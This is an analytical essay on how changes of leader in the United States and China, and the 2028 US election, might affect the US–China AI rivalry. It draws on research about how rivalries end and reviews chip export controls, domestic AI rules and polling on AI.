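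A Democrat would have different supporters, though with some overlap. In 2023 Mattes expected continuity towards China whoever won the next election, because China was America's main challenger and both parties were competing for the same blue-collar voters. Joe Biden had continued Trump's trade war for much the same reason. Mattes also worried that polarisation might lead each new administration to undo the last one's work just because the other side had done it. If that has happened, a century of data on stable democracies is a poor guide to how a new president would treat existing policy in 2029.

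Researchers disagree most about how much a successor chosen by Xi would change. Leeds and Mattes would expect continuity, since the new leader would depend on the same officials and generals. In Jones and Olken's formula, a successor just like Xi (ρ = 1) would produce no visible change, however powerful the office is. But Licht argues that an autocrat's heir is "free to operate as they please". Both views could be right at different times, since an heir surrounded by Xi's appointees would probably leave AI policy alone for the first year or two but could do much more after replacing them. American officials might test the new leader in those first years, before the heir had a chance to change anything.

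A leader who defeated Xi's allies would have the most freedom to change policy and the most reason to. Deng Xiaoping did something like this in the late 1970s, when he pushed aside Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, and opened up the economy. A study that identifies supporters by party would miss this change, since both men were Communists. Such a successor to Xi would be busy at first with enemies at home, and foreign governments might not bother to test someone who could fall within months. None of this shows which way policy would change, and the new leader might spend more or less on AI. In Jones and Olken's data, the average change in economic growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, because some successors did better and others did worse.

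The table only ranks the effects by size, because no study has measured how a change of leader affects AI policy. Few of the cases involve nuclear powers, and about 30% of the years in Wu, Licht and Wolford's sample came before nuclear weapons existed. Nuclear weapons give a rival good reason to test a new leader more gently, perhaps by restricting rare earth exports instead of moving warships, and a study of military disputes would not count such a test.

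Timing is a bigger problem. Jones and Olken compared five-year averages, and the benefits Marx and colleagues found built up gradually over a term. If AGI arrives within two years of a succession, most of the effects these studies measure would come too late to matter, but the most dangerous period of the turnover trap would come soon enough. AI could also bring the trap back for leaders who have been in office for years. Chinese officials have had a long time to learn how Trump reacts to tariffs and to pressure on Taiwan, but they have never seen how any president would react to a report that China was about to build AGI first.

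## Would the rivalry outlast the present leaders?

The rivalry between the United States and China would probably outlast both Trump and Xi. Their successors would still lead the world's two most powerful countries and disagree about Taiwan. The competition to build AGI first is newer and depends more on what each government believes about the other, so a new leader could change it more easily.

### Reasons for it to continue

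Even a government that trusts its rival's present leader has to worry about what the rival could do with a large lead in power, because a successor would inherit the lead. AI increases this worry for anyone who accepts what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first-mover advantage would grow until the leading country could disable its opponents' defences with little loss to itself. A US president who believed this would want to stay ahead of China no matter who led it.

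Taiwan would be a problem for any successor. China claims the island, the United States sells it weapons, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

They also explain why military uses of AI would frighten both sides. Automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could overestimate its own strength and go into a confrontation expecting to win. One side might not know the other had already broken into its computer systems.

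Many companies and officials benefit from the rivalry, and they would still have the same interests under a new leader. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American AI companies use competition with China as an argument against regulation. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, though it never became law. In China, officials can advance their careers by backing the technologies that Xi favours. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of Moutai, a state-owned liquor company that set up two funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology.

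Both American parties also support competing with China. In January 2023 the House voted 365–65 to create a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and most Democrats voted in favour. In 2024 a congressional commission appointed by both parties' leaders recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to build AGI. The parties agree less about how to compete, and Republicans disagree among themselves about selling chips to China.

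Finally, leaders take a risk when they compromise first. Between 1950 and 1990, leaders who offered to cooperate with a rival and got nothing in return were more likely to lose office than leaders who took a harder line.

### Reasons it could ease

Neither country would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues think this gives both a reason to share ways of making AI safe. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But the Cold War went on for decades afterwards, so a shared danger may lead to cooperation on safety without ending the rivalry.

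The two economies also depend on each other, which Williams considers the main difference from the Cold War. Cutting off trade would hurt both countries. But dependence also gives each side something to threaten the other with, as the restrictions on chips and rare earths show. Both governments are now trying to reduce their dependence, and trade will restrain them less as they succeed.

Cost could matter more to a new leader than to Xi, who has made technological self-reliance part of his legacy. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, and their income from land and taxes has been falling. A successor who had to rescue local governments' finances might welcome a truce that made some of this spending unnecessary.

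A leader can also choose to compete less, even if the rival government hasn't become friendlier. Trump has promised to win the AI race, but he has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### How rivalries end

Political scientists call a long-lasting hostile competition between the same two states an enduring rivalry. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classed only 63 of them, about 5%, as enduring. These were pairs of states that had at least six military disputes over at least 20 years. Most rivalries therefore fade early. Diehl and Goertz argue that ending an enduring one usually takes a political shock, such as a world war, a rapid shift in power or a change of regime. Most shocks don't end a rivalry, however, and an ordinary change of leader isn't a shock in this sense.

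Bennett argued in *Democracy, regime change, and rivalry termination* (1996) that rivalries are more likely to end when a rival changes its regime, becomes more democratic or is already a democracy. In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), he used 63 enduring rivalries to test domestic explanations against shocks and security threats. Domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of a rivalry's end. The results for shocks depended on how he measured them, which weakens Diehl and Goertz's case.

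Bennett also found that rivalries become more likely to end as they get older. In the kind of model he used, the chance that a rivalry of age *t* ends in a given year, if it has lasted that long, is roughly

*h*(*t*) = λ*kt*^(*k* − 1)

where λ sets the overall level and *k* sets how the chance changes with age. If *k* is 1, age makes no difference. Bennett's result means that *k* is greater than 1. If *k* were 2, for example, a rivalry would be twice as likely to end in its 40th year as in its 20th. Applying this to the United States and China is difficult because it isn't clear how old their rivalry is. They fought each other in Korea in 1950, but were on fairly good terms for much of the period between 1972 and the 2010s. If the present rivalry is a new one, it is still young.

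Of the 139 rivalries since 1815 covered in *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria, 2026), about 55% ended in peaceful de-escalation, which is somewhat encouraging. About 45% ended when one side lost its capacity to compete, usually through military defeat or collapse. Nuclear weapons make it almost impossible for the United States or China to defeat the other militarily. That makes peace or collapse the likelier ending, but it could also make the rivalry last longer.

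Echevarria's numbers come from *How Rivalries End* by Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly (2013), who also studied 32 attempts to calm rivalries in ten trouble spots. In their account, governments keep old policies until a shock makes them doubt their expectations of the rival. Someone in power then has to try a different approach, and the rival has to respond well enough, for long enough, to confirm the new expectations. A new leader can help because he is less committed to the old policy, but he can't end the rivalry if the other government treats his offers as a trick.

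*Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* (Cox, 2010) argues that rivalries end after repeated policy failures lead a government to rethink its approach, usually alongside a dramatic change of leadership. A government that wants peace with its neighbours may still get it with only some of them. In the 1920s and 1930s, Peru settled its main disputes with Chile and Colombia, but its dispute with Ecuador lasted into the 1990s.

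More recent studies disagree about how much a change of leadership matters. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) found that rivalries were much more likely to end after a change in the groups that keep a leader in office. Saunders (2023) found no such effect in rivalries that ended between 1919 and 2010. He argues that earlier researchers confused changes of supporters with deeper changes in how a country is governed, which often happen at the same time. New institutions are hard to undo, so they reassure a rival in a way that a new leader's good intentions can't. If Saunders is right, neither a Democratic president nor an heir chosen by Xi would do much to end the rivalry, since both would govern through the institutions they inherited.

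### Four times when tensions eased

Joseph Stalin died on March 5, 1953, and two weeks later his successors decided to end the Korean War. Talks had been stuck over the return of prisoners, but the two sides signed an armistice in July. The new Soviet leaders also gave up territorial claims against Turkey. Much else had changed, though. Dwight Eisenhower had become president in January after promising to end the war, and the fighting had exhausted China and North Korea. The larger rivalry soon resumed. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in East Germany in June, and no American president met a Soviet leader until 1955. In 1962, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

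Neither country had a new leader when the United States opened relations with China. When Henry Kissinger secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, Richard Nixon had been president for two and a half years and Mao had ruled for more than two decades. Nixon followed in February 1972. The main change was that Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, which gave Mao a reason to want American help. Nixon wanted pressure on Moscow and a way out of Vietnam. His election in 1968 probably still mattered, because his long record as an anti-communist made it hard for opponents to call him weak. The two governments found wording that let them put aside their dispute over Taiwan without resolving it.

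China changed more at home than abroad after Mao died in September 1976. His successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's most radical allies arrested within a month but promised to uphold Mao's decisions. Deng Xiaoping returned to office in July 1977 and became the dominant leader in December 1978. That same month, 27 months after Mao's death, China and the United States announced full diplomatic relations. By then Jimmy Carter had replaced Gerald Ford, and Vietnam had just signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, which alarmed China's leaders. Relations had already begun to thaw under Mao. Deng's main contribution was to open the economy, which gave China a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the United States. He was still willing to use force, and ordered an invasion of Vietnam in February 1979.

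Mikhail Gorbachev is the best evidence that a leader can make a difference. He became general secretary in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles. The Soviet economy was stagnating and the war in Afghanistan was going badly, so any Soviet leader had reasons to want a deal. But Gorbachev's two predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, had faced the same problems without offering comparable concessions, and under Andropov, Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks. Gorbachev dropped the demand that a missile deal also limit American missile defences. The comparison is imperfect because oil prices collapsed after he took over, and Chernenko's government had already agreed to resume talks.

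Relations improved in all four cases, so these cases can't show how often a new leader brings improvement, but they do suggest how long it might take. If a president who took office in January 2029 needed as long as Gorbachev, a major agreement would come in October 2031, about a year after the median date for AGI on Metaculus. The Korean armistice was faster partly because negotiators had already settled most of the terms. If Trump and Xi left an AI agreement nearly finished, a successor could complete it just as quickly.

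Gorbachev's example is also a warning against treating any rivalry as permanent. The opening chapter of *How Rivalries End* notes that most analysts assumed the division between East and West would last and were surprised when it ended.

### Is there a race to AGI?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. It argues that there was no race yet by that standard, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models and researchers still moved between countries and companies. Many leading models were also open-weight, and a government determined to win would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best work.

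Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made much the same case in an October 2026 paper with Rendall. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public statements or actions clearly show that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Both papers rely on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying and have an interest in exaggerating the threat, so their claims need checking, though they may still be true. China could also be keeping a project secret.

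Williams thinks the competition is real and that the stakes "will not permit either nation to relent". He points out that Xi has called on scientists to fight on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". At a major meeting in 2024, the Party promised to direct state funds and venture capital into new technologies. Cities have done the same, and Hefei alone runs 12 government-backed funds for emerging industries.

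This evidence shows that China wants to lead in technology, but not that it is racing to AGI. Xi's speech was about science and technology in general, and the money also goes to robots, biotechnology and quantum computing. Williams himself expects AI to become a "normal technology" like electricity. Chinese companies show stronger signs of interest in AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's main objective. On balance, China is competing hard in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is organising the country to reach AGI first. That judgement would have to change if Beijing began to concentrate chips in a few laboratories, stop the release of open models and restrict researchers' travel.

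### Beliefs and capabilities

The dispute matters because a new leader can drop a mistaken belief much faster than change the balance of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the difference with a simple game. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to one country, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the values matters. The last column is a variation on their game in which racing alone is worse than nobody racing.

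| Outcome for one country | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Racing alone is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing is the better choice if | Always | *q* > 0 | *q* > ½ |

Here *q* is the chance that the rival races. In the last column, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, so racing is better only when *q* is more than one-half.

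Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see less value in racing alone, while the rival holds back, than its advocates do. The rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and the leader might lose control of its own AI. Abiri adds that leads in AI disappear quickly, citing a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, although easy tests exaggerate such changes. But if racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, the slightest suspicion that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. The case for restraint is much stronger if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. It is also stronger if racing makes the rival more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe.

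If the advocates of racing are right about the values, a new president would race whatever he thought China would do, and only a change in what winning or losing meant could stop him. If racing alone is worse, a president who puts *q* at 40% should hold back and one who puts it at 60% should race, even if both have read the same intelligence reports. Replacing one with the other could start a race or prevent one.

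A false belief that the other country is racing can also become true. If the United States races because it thinks China is racing, China may start to race in response, and both will build data centers and military systems that outlast the leaders who ordered them. A president who takes office in 2029 might doubt that China ever wanted a race but find that China is racing by then.

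## What changed in American AI policy when presidents changed?

Since 2017, new presidents have kept most of the chip restrictions they inherited and changed domestic AI rules more freely. The largest changes in which chips China could buy came partway through presidencies, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The evidence is limited because there have been only three handovers, all involving Trump. Each handover also changed the party in power, so they are a better guide to what a Democrat might do in 2029 than to what Vance might do.

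### Three handovers

Barack Obama left little AI policy for Trump to reverse in 2017. Obama's administration had published a research plan for AI in 2016, which Trump's administration later updated. Obama had also blocked a Chinese purchase of a chip-equipment maker's American business, and nine months later Trump blocked the purchase of an American chip designer. Trump did reverse the general approach to China, declaring it a strategic competitor and imposing tariffs, but he mostly added to existing AI policy. Brookings describes two executive orders, one launching a research and training programme called the American AI Initiative and another on the government's own use of AI. In August 2020 his administration announced $1 billion over five years for AI and quantum research.

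Biden kept Trump's tariffs, restrictions on Chinese technology companies and AI Initiative, but revoked his orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. His main additions were $52.7 billion for American chip manufacturing and research under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, much wider chip controls, limits on American investment in Chinese AI, and safety reporting by AI developers. Before the 2024 election, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* compared the two presidents' records, found a surprising amount of overlap and argued that Biden had often expanded on what Trump began.

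On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order. He kept the existing chip controls on China, the investment limits and the government's model-testing institute, which his administration renamed CAISI. The week before he left office, Biden had ordered agencies to open federal land to data centers. Trump replaced that order six months later with one that had much the same purpose.

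### The chip controls

The first Trump administration restricted sales to individual Chinese companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American sales to ZTE, a telecoms company that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement, but it lifted the ban in July after Trump intervened. In May 2019 it required licences for sales to Huawei. Huawei could still get chips from foreign factories, so in 2020 Commerce extended the restriction to foreign-made chips that relied on American technology. That December it also required licences for sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and said it would refuse them for machines used to make advanced chips (10 nanometers or below).

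Biden's rule of October 7, 2022 covered all of China and set limits by performance. Commerce now calls its measure total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The rule restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also restricted machines for making advanced chips, and it covered foreign-made chips through the method that Trump's officials had used against Huawei.

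Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the full processing power of its newest chip (a TPP of about 15,800) but slower connections. On October 17, 2023, the Biden administration dropped the connection test. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did some weaker chips if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the lower thresholds, 2,400.

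In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained barred. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers set during training. Days before the May 15 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government took another 18 months to formally remove most of it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

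Trump changed direction on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, which Biden had allowed, by requiring a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule published in January 2026 allowed officials to consider such sales case by case, instead of presuming that they should be denied.

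The Commerce Department approved far more chip sales than Nvidia and AMD seem to have made. By May 11, 2026, it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. A House committee released the figures in November, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips. Sales also depend on Beijing, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying the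 H20 in 2025.

The committee's figures came out during a wider dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

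A new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American companies' operations there.

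Commerce normally writes these rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The administration announced it in the same week as Trump's trip to China, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions among his officials over chip sales. Bessent said on November 20 that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

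Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over the rental of computing power. Another 2026 bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt restrictions on chipmaking machines as strict as the American ones. Companies in those two countries make many of the most important machines.

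### The domestic rules

Biden's order of October 2023, which lasted less than 15 months, was the most ambitious American attempt to regulate advanced AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no model had reached when Biden signed the order. Brookings considered it one of the only legally binding transparency requirements for the most powerful models.

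Trump set out his replacement for Biden's AI policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had more than 90 recommendations. The administration wanted to remove regulations, build data centers faster and sell American AI abroad. The same day, Trump signed an order against ideological bias in the AI that federal agencies buy. But the plan kept some of Biden's priorities, including government testing of models for security risks. It also recommended stricter enforcement of chip export controls, in the same month that the administration agreed to let H20 chip sales to China resume.

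In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework for AI legislation. In July, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as proposed but not enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

Trump has often preferred agreements with companies to binding rules. After he ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, the companies involved signed memorandums with the administration, E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* reports. In March 2026, seven companies promised that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). But companies that refuse his administration's terms can be penalised. When Anthropic insisted on safeguards for military use of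 its models, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

In 2026 Trump moved partway back towards Biden's policy on safety. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had caused alarm in April. On May 21 Trump refused to sign an order on advanced models because, Newsday reports, he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a weaker version. Under it, companies may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

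Trump's AI order lets companies choose whether to report, which Biden's order required them to do. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* therefore goes too far in comparing the new system closely to Biden's. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the voluntary system could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

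Trump's position shifted more quickly in September. In the middle of the month, after leading AI companies had asked for slower development and federal legislation, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). About two weeks later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding".

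In December the companies and the administration set the first dates:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

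The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the pledges are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A new president could abandon the accord without revoking anything. Vance might well keep it, since on the day of the signing he praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

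### Changes between and within presidencies

A simple way to compare the changes in chip policy is by the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy after each one.

| Date | Event | Best Nvidia chip for China | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Biden replaces Trump | A100 | 4,992 |
| October 2022 | Biden limits chips with fast connections | H800, released in 2023 | About 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Biden limits processing power alone | H20, released in 2024 | 2,368 |
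| January 2025 | Trump replaces Biden | H20 | 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Trump stops H20 sales | Weaker chips | Below 2,368 |
| July 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales | H20 | 2,368 |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | H200 | About 15,800 |

Neither handover in the table changed the best chip available to China. Biden's 2023 rule cut that chip's total processing performance (TPP) by a factor of nearly seven, and Trump's H200 decision raised it by the same factor. TPP somewhat exaggerates the second change, because the H20 has fast memory and runs trained models better than its score suggests. Even so, the reversals on sales to China within Trump's second term were clearly larger than any change at a handover.

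The comparison is closer for chip sales to the rest of the world. The Trump administration made a large reversal when it ended Biden's diffusion rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries. But the rule never took full effect, and in November 2026 the Trump administration reintroduced some control over sales to third countries.

A change of president can alter chip policy long after the first 100 days. Biden's administration had spent years stopping China from buying chips like the H200, and Kamala Harris, his vice president, would probably have continued that policy if she had won in 2024. The H200 decision was therefore probably an effect of the handover, although it came almost 11 months after Trump returned to office. The most important chip decisions of the two previous terms took even longer. Trump restricted Huawei 28 months after he first took office, and Biden's first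 big chip rule came after 21 months.

Each of Biden's rules closed gaps in the last, so his changes all went in one direction. Trump tightened, loosened and loosened again within eight months, and then restricted remote access a year later. Those swings happened under one president, so a change of party can't explain them. More likely causes are bargaining with Beijing, lobbying by Nvidia, the Megaspeed scandal and shifts in which officials had the most influence. The ZTE reversal in 2018 suggests that Trump's readiness to trade away restrictions is a lasting trait, and a successor from his own party might not share it.

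Domestic rules followed a different pattern. Trump ended mandatory reporting within a day of taking office in 2025 and has not restored it. His later moves towards voluntary review and outside auditors are real changes, but smaller ones. Events also shaped policy under both presidents. Biden wrote his order after ChatGPT made AI a political issue, and Trump brought back a form of review after Mythos alarmed officials.

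Forecasts from 2024 fit this pattern: Trump's party and first-term record were a good guide to his domestic policy but not to his dealings with Beijing. Brookings expected him to revoke Biden's order and thought he might favour voluntary commitments by companies, and he did both. It also expected chip restrictions to continue or tighten, and found it hard to imagine official talks with China continuing uninterrupted. Trump has since approved sales of H200 chips to China and discussed AI with Xi.

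### Why laws and spending lasted longer

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing a law takes both houses of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Trump created the American AI Initiative by executive order in 2019. Congress wrote a version of it into law in January 2021, through a defence bill passed over his veto. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* shows that the law was still in force in 2026, after the presidency had changed parties twice.

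That example doesn't prove that putting a policy into law makes it last. Congress tends to pass laws that both parties like, and a policy that both parties like would probably survive as an order too. The restrictions on Huawei have lasted since 2019 under both parties, although the Commerce Department could lift them without a vote in Congress. The CHIPS Act is a better test because Trump asked Congress to abolish it in March 2025. Congress left it in place and a few months later raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. By then Biden's officials had signed contracts for more than $30 billion in grants, and companies were building factories in states that Republicans represented.

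Trump could still change how the government used the money, because appropriations protect the amount a government spends better than the purpose. In August 2025 his administration turned grants promised to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company, and it withdrew funding from a research centre that Biden's officials had set up.

Company spending lasted because the companies expected to profit under either party and both presidents wanted the data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $230 billion on capital investments in 2024 and about $400 billion in 2025, much of it for AI. On his second day back in office, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a data-center project whose first site in Texas had been under construction since 2024. A future president could slow new projects by withholding permits or restricting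 imports, but would have little reason to close a working data center.

A law is less likely to last when the president doesn't want to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it during 2025 while he arranged a deal.

Chip controls are easy to change because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president's officials decide which chips need a licence and who gets one. The act has stayed in force through two changes of party. Unless Congress legislates its own limits, the president who takes office in 2029 will have the same freedom to restrict the H200's successors or allow their sale.

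## What could the 2028 American election change?

The president elected in November 2028 could change the rules on selling chips to China within days of taking office, but would probably need Congress's help to stop American companies from building more powerful AI. A Republican who wanted to hold China back could therefore act faster than a Democrat who wanted to slow AI down everywhere. Voters have already chosen some of the senators the next president will face, because those elected in November 2026 serve until January 2033.

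### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers comfortably in the 2026 midterms. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting the independents who caucus with them (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). By November 22 they had won 258 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 44 (CBS News, 2026, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*). *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) attributes the result to the war with Iran, high prices and Trump's unpopularity, so AI was not the main reason.

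Until January 2029, Trump can veto any bill this Congress passes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republican senators to pass an AI law. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour. They could not get that many Republican votes for most AI regulation, but perhaps could for chip controls, which some Republicans also want to tighten.

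Democrats can do other things without Trump's agreement. They can block the federal AI standard he wants. Their senators can reject his nominees, including the Commerce Department officials who run export controls. House committees can make companies hand over documents and make executives testify. Before the election, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar said his party would bring AI chief executives before Congress if it won the House (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Democrats can also attach conditions on AI to the yearly spending and defence bills, which Trump would find awkward to veto.

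Voters were clearer about data centers. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts 41 ballot measures about them, all but one of which went against the data centers. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that want tax breaks. Campaigners tend to propose such measures where a project has already annoyed people, so the results exaggerate national opposition. But New York has also passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and Amy Acton was elected governor of Ohio after calling for a "conditional moratorium".

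The votes against data centers may also discourage investment. Merchant quotes the news site Semafor, which the day after the election called the votes a rebuke "sure to rattle investors", who already had doubts about the AI construction boom. Semafor was predicting how investors would react, so the quote isn't evidence that they had pulled back. Local bans could also affect the competition with China. A ban in one town moves a project elsewhere, but moratoria in several large states would slow the growth of American compute before a new president took office.

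### What voters think and what they vote on

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an October poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September poll, half of voters said it was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half consider competing with China highly important.

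Other polls found similar results, but the wording of some makes agreement easy. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76% and innovation 12%. The question did not suggest that safety might cost money or take time. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

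The newsletter Transformer's series on the 2028 election, which includes Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026), has a poll headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". But a slowdown could mean anything from longer safety tests to a worldwide halt, and support for it may depend on whether China slows down too. When Fox News (2026) polled voters on AI regulation in May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. A candidate who promises a joint slowdown with China would therefore find it easier to win a Democratic primary than a Republican one.

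Very few people vote mainly on AI. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, voters could name any issue as the most important to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, while 22% named the economy, Hashim and colleagues report. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% of voters chose AI as "the most important problem facing the US today".

The numbers are much higher when a question is only about AI. On Election Day, Reuters/Ipsos reported that 42% of registered voters considered limiting AI data centers very important or their most important issue. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a poll in which 81% called it essential or important for 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. These answers reflect what voters would like to hear from candidates, but they aren't evidence that anyone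 would switch parties over AI.

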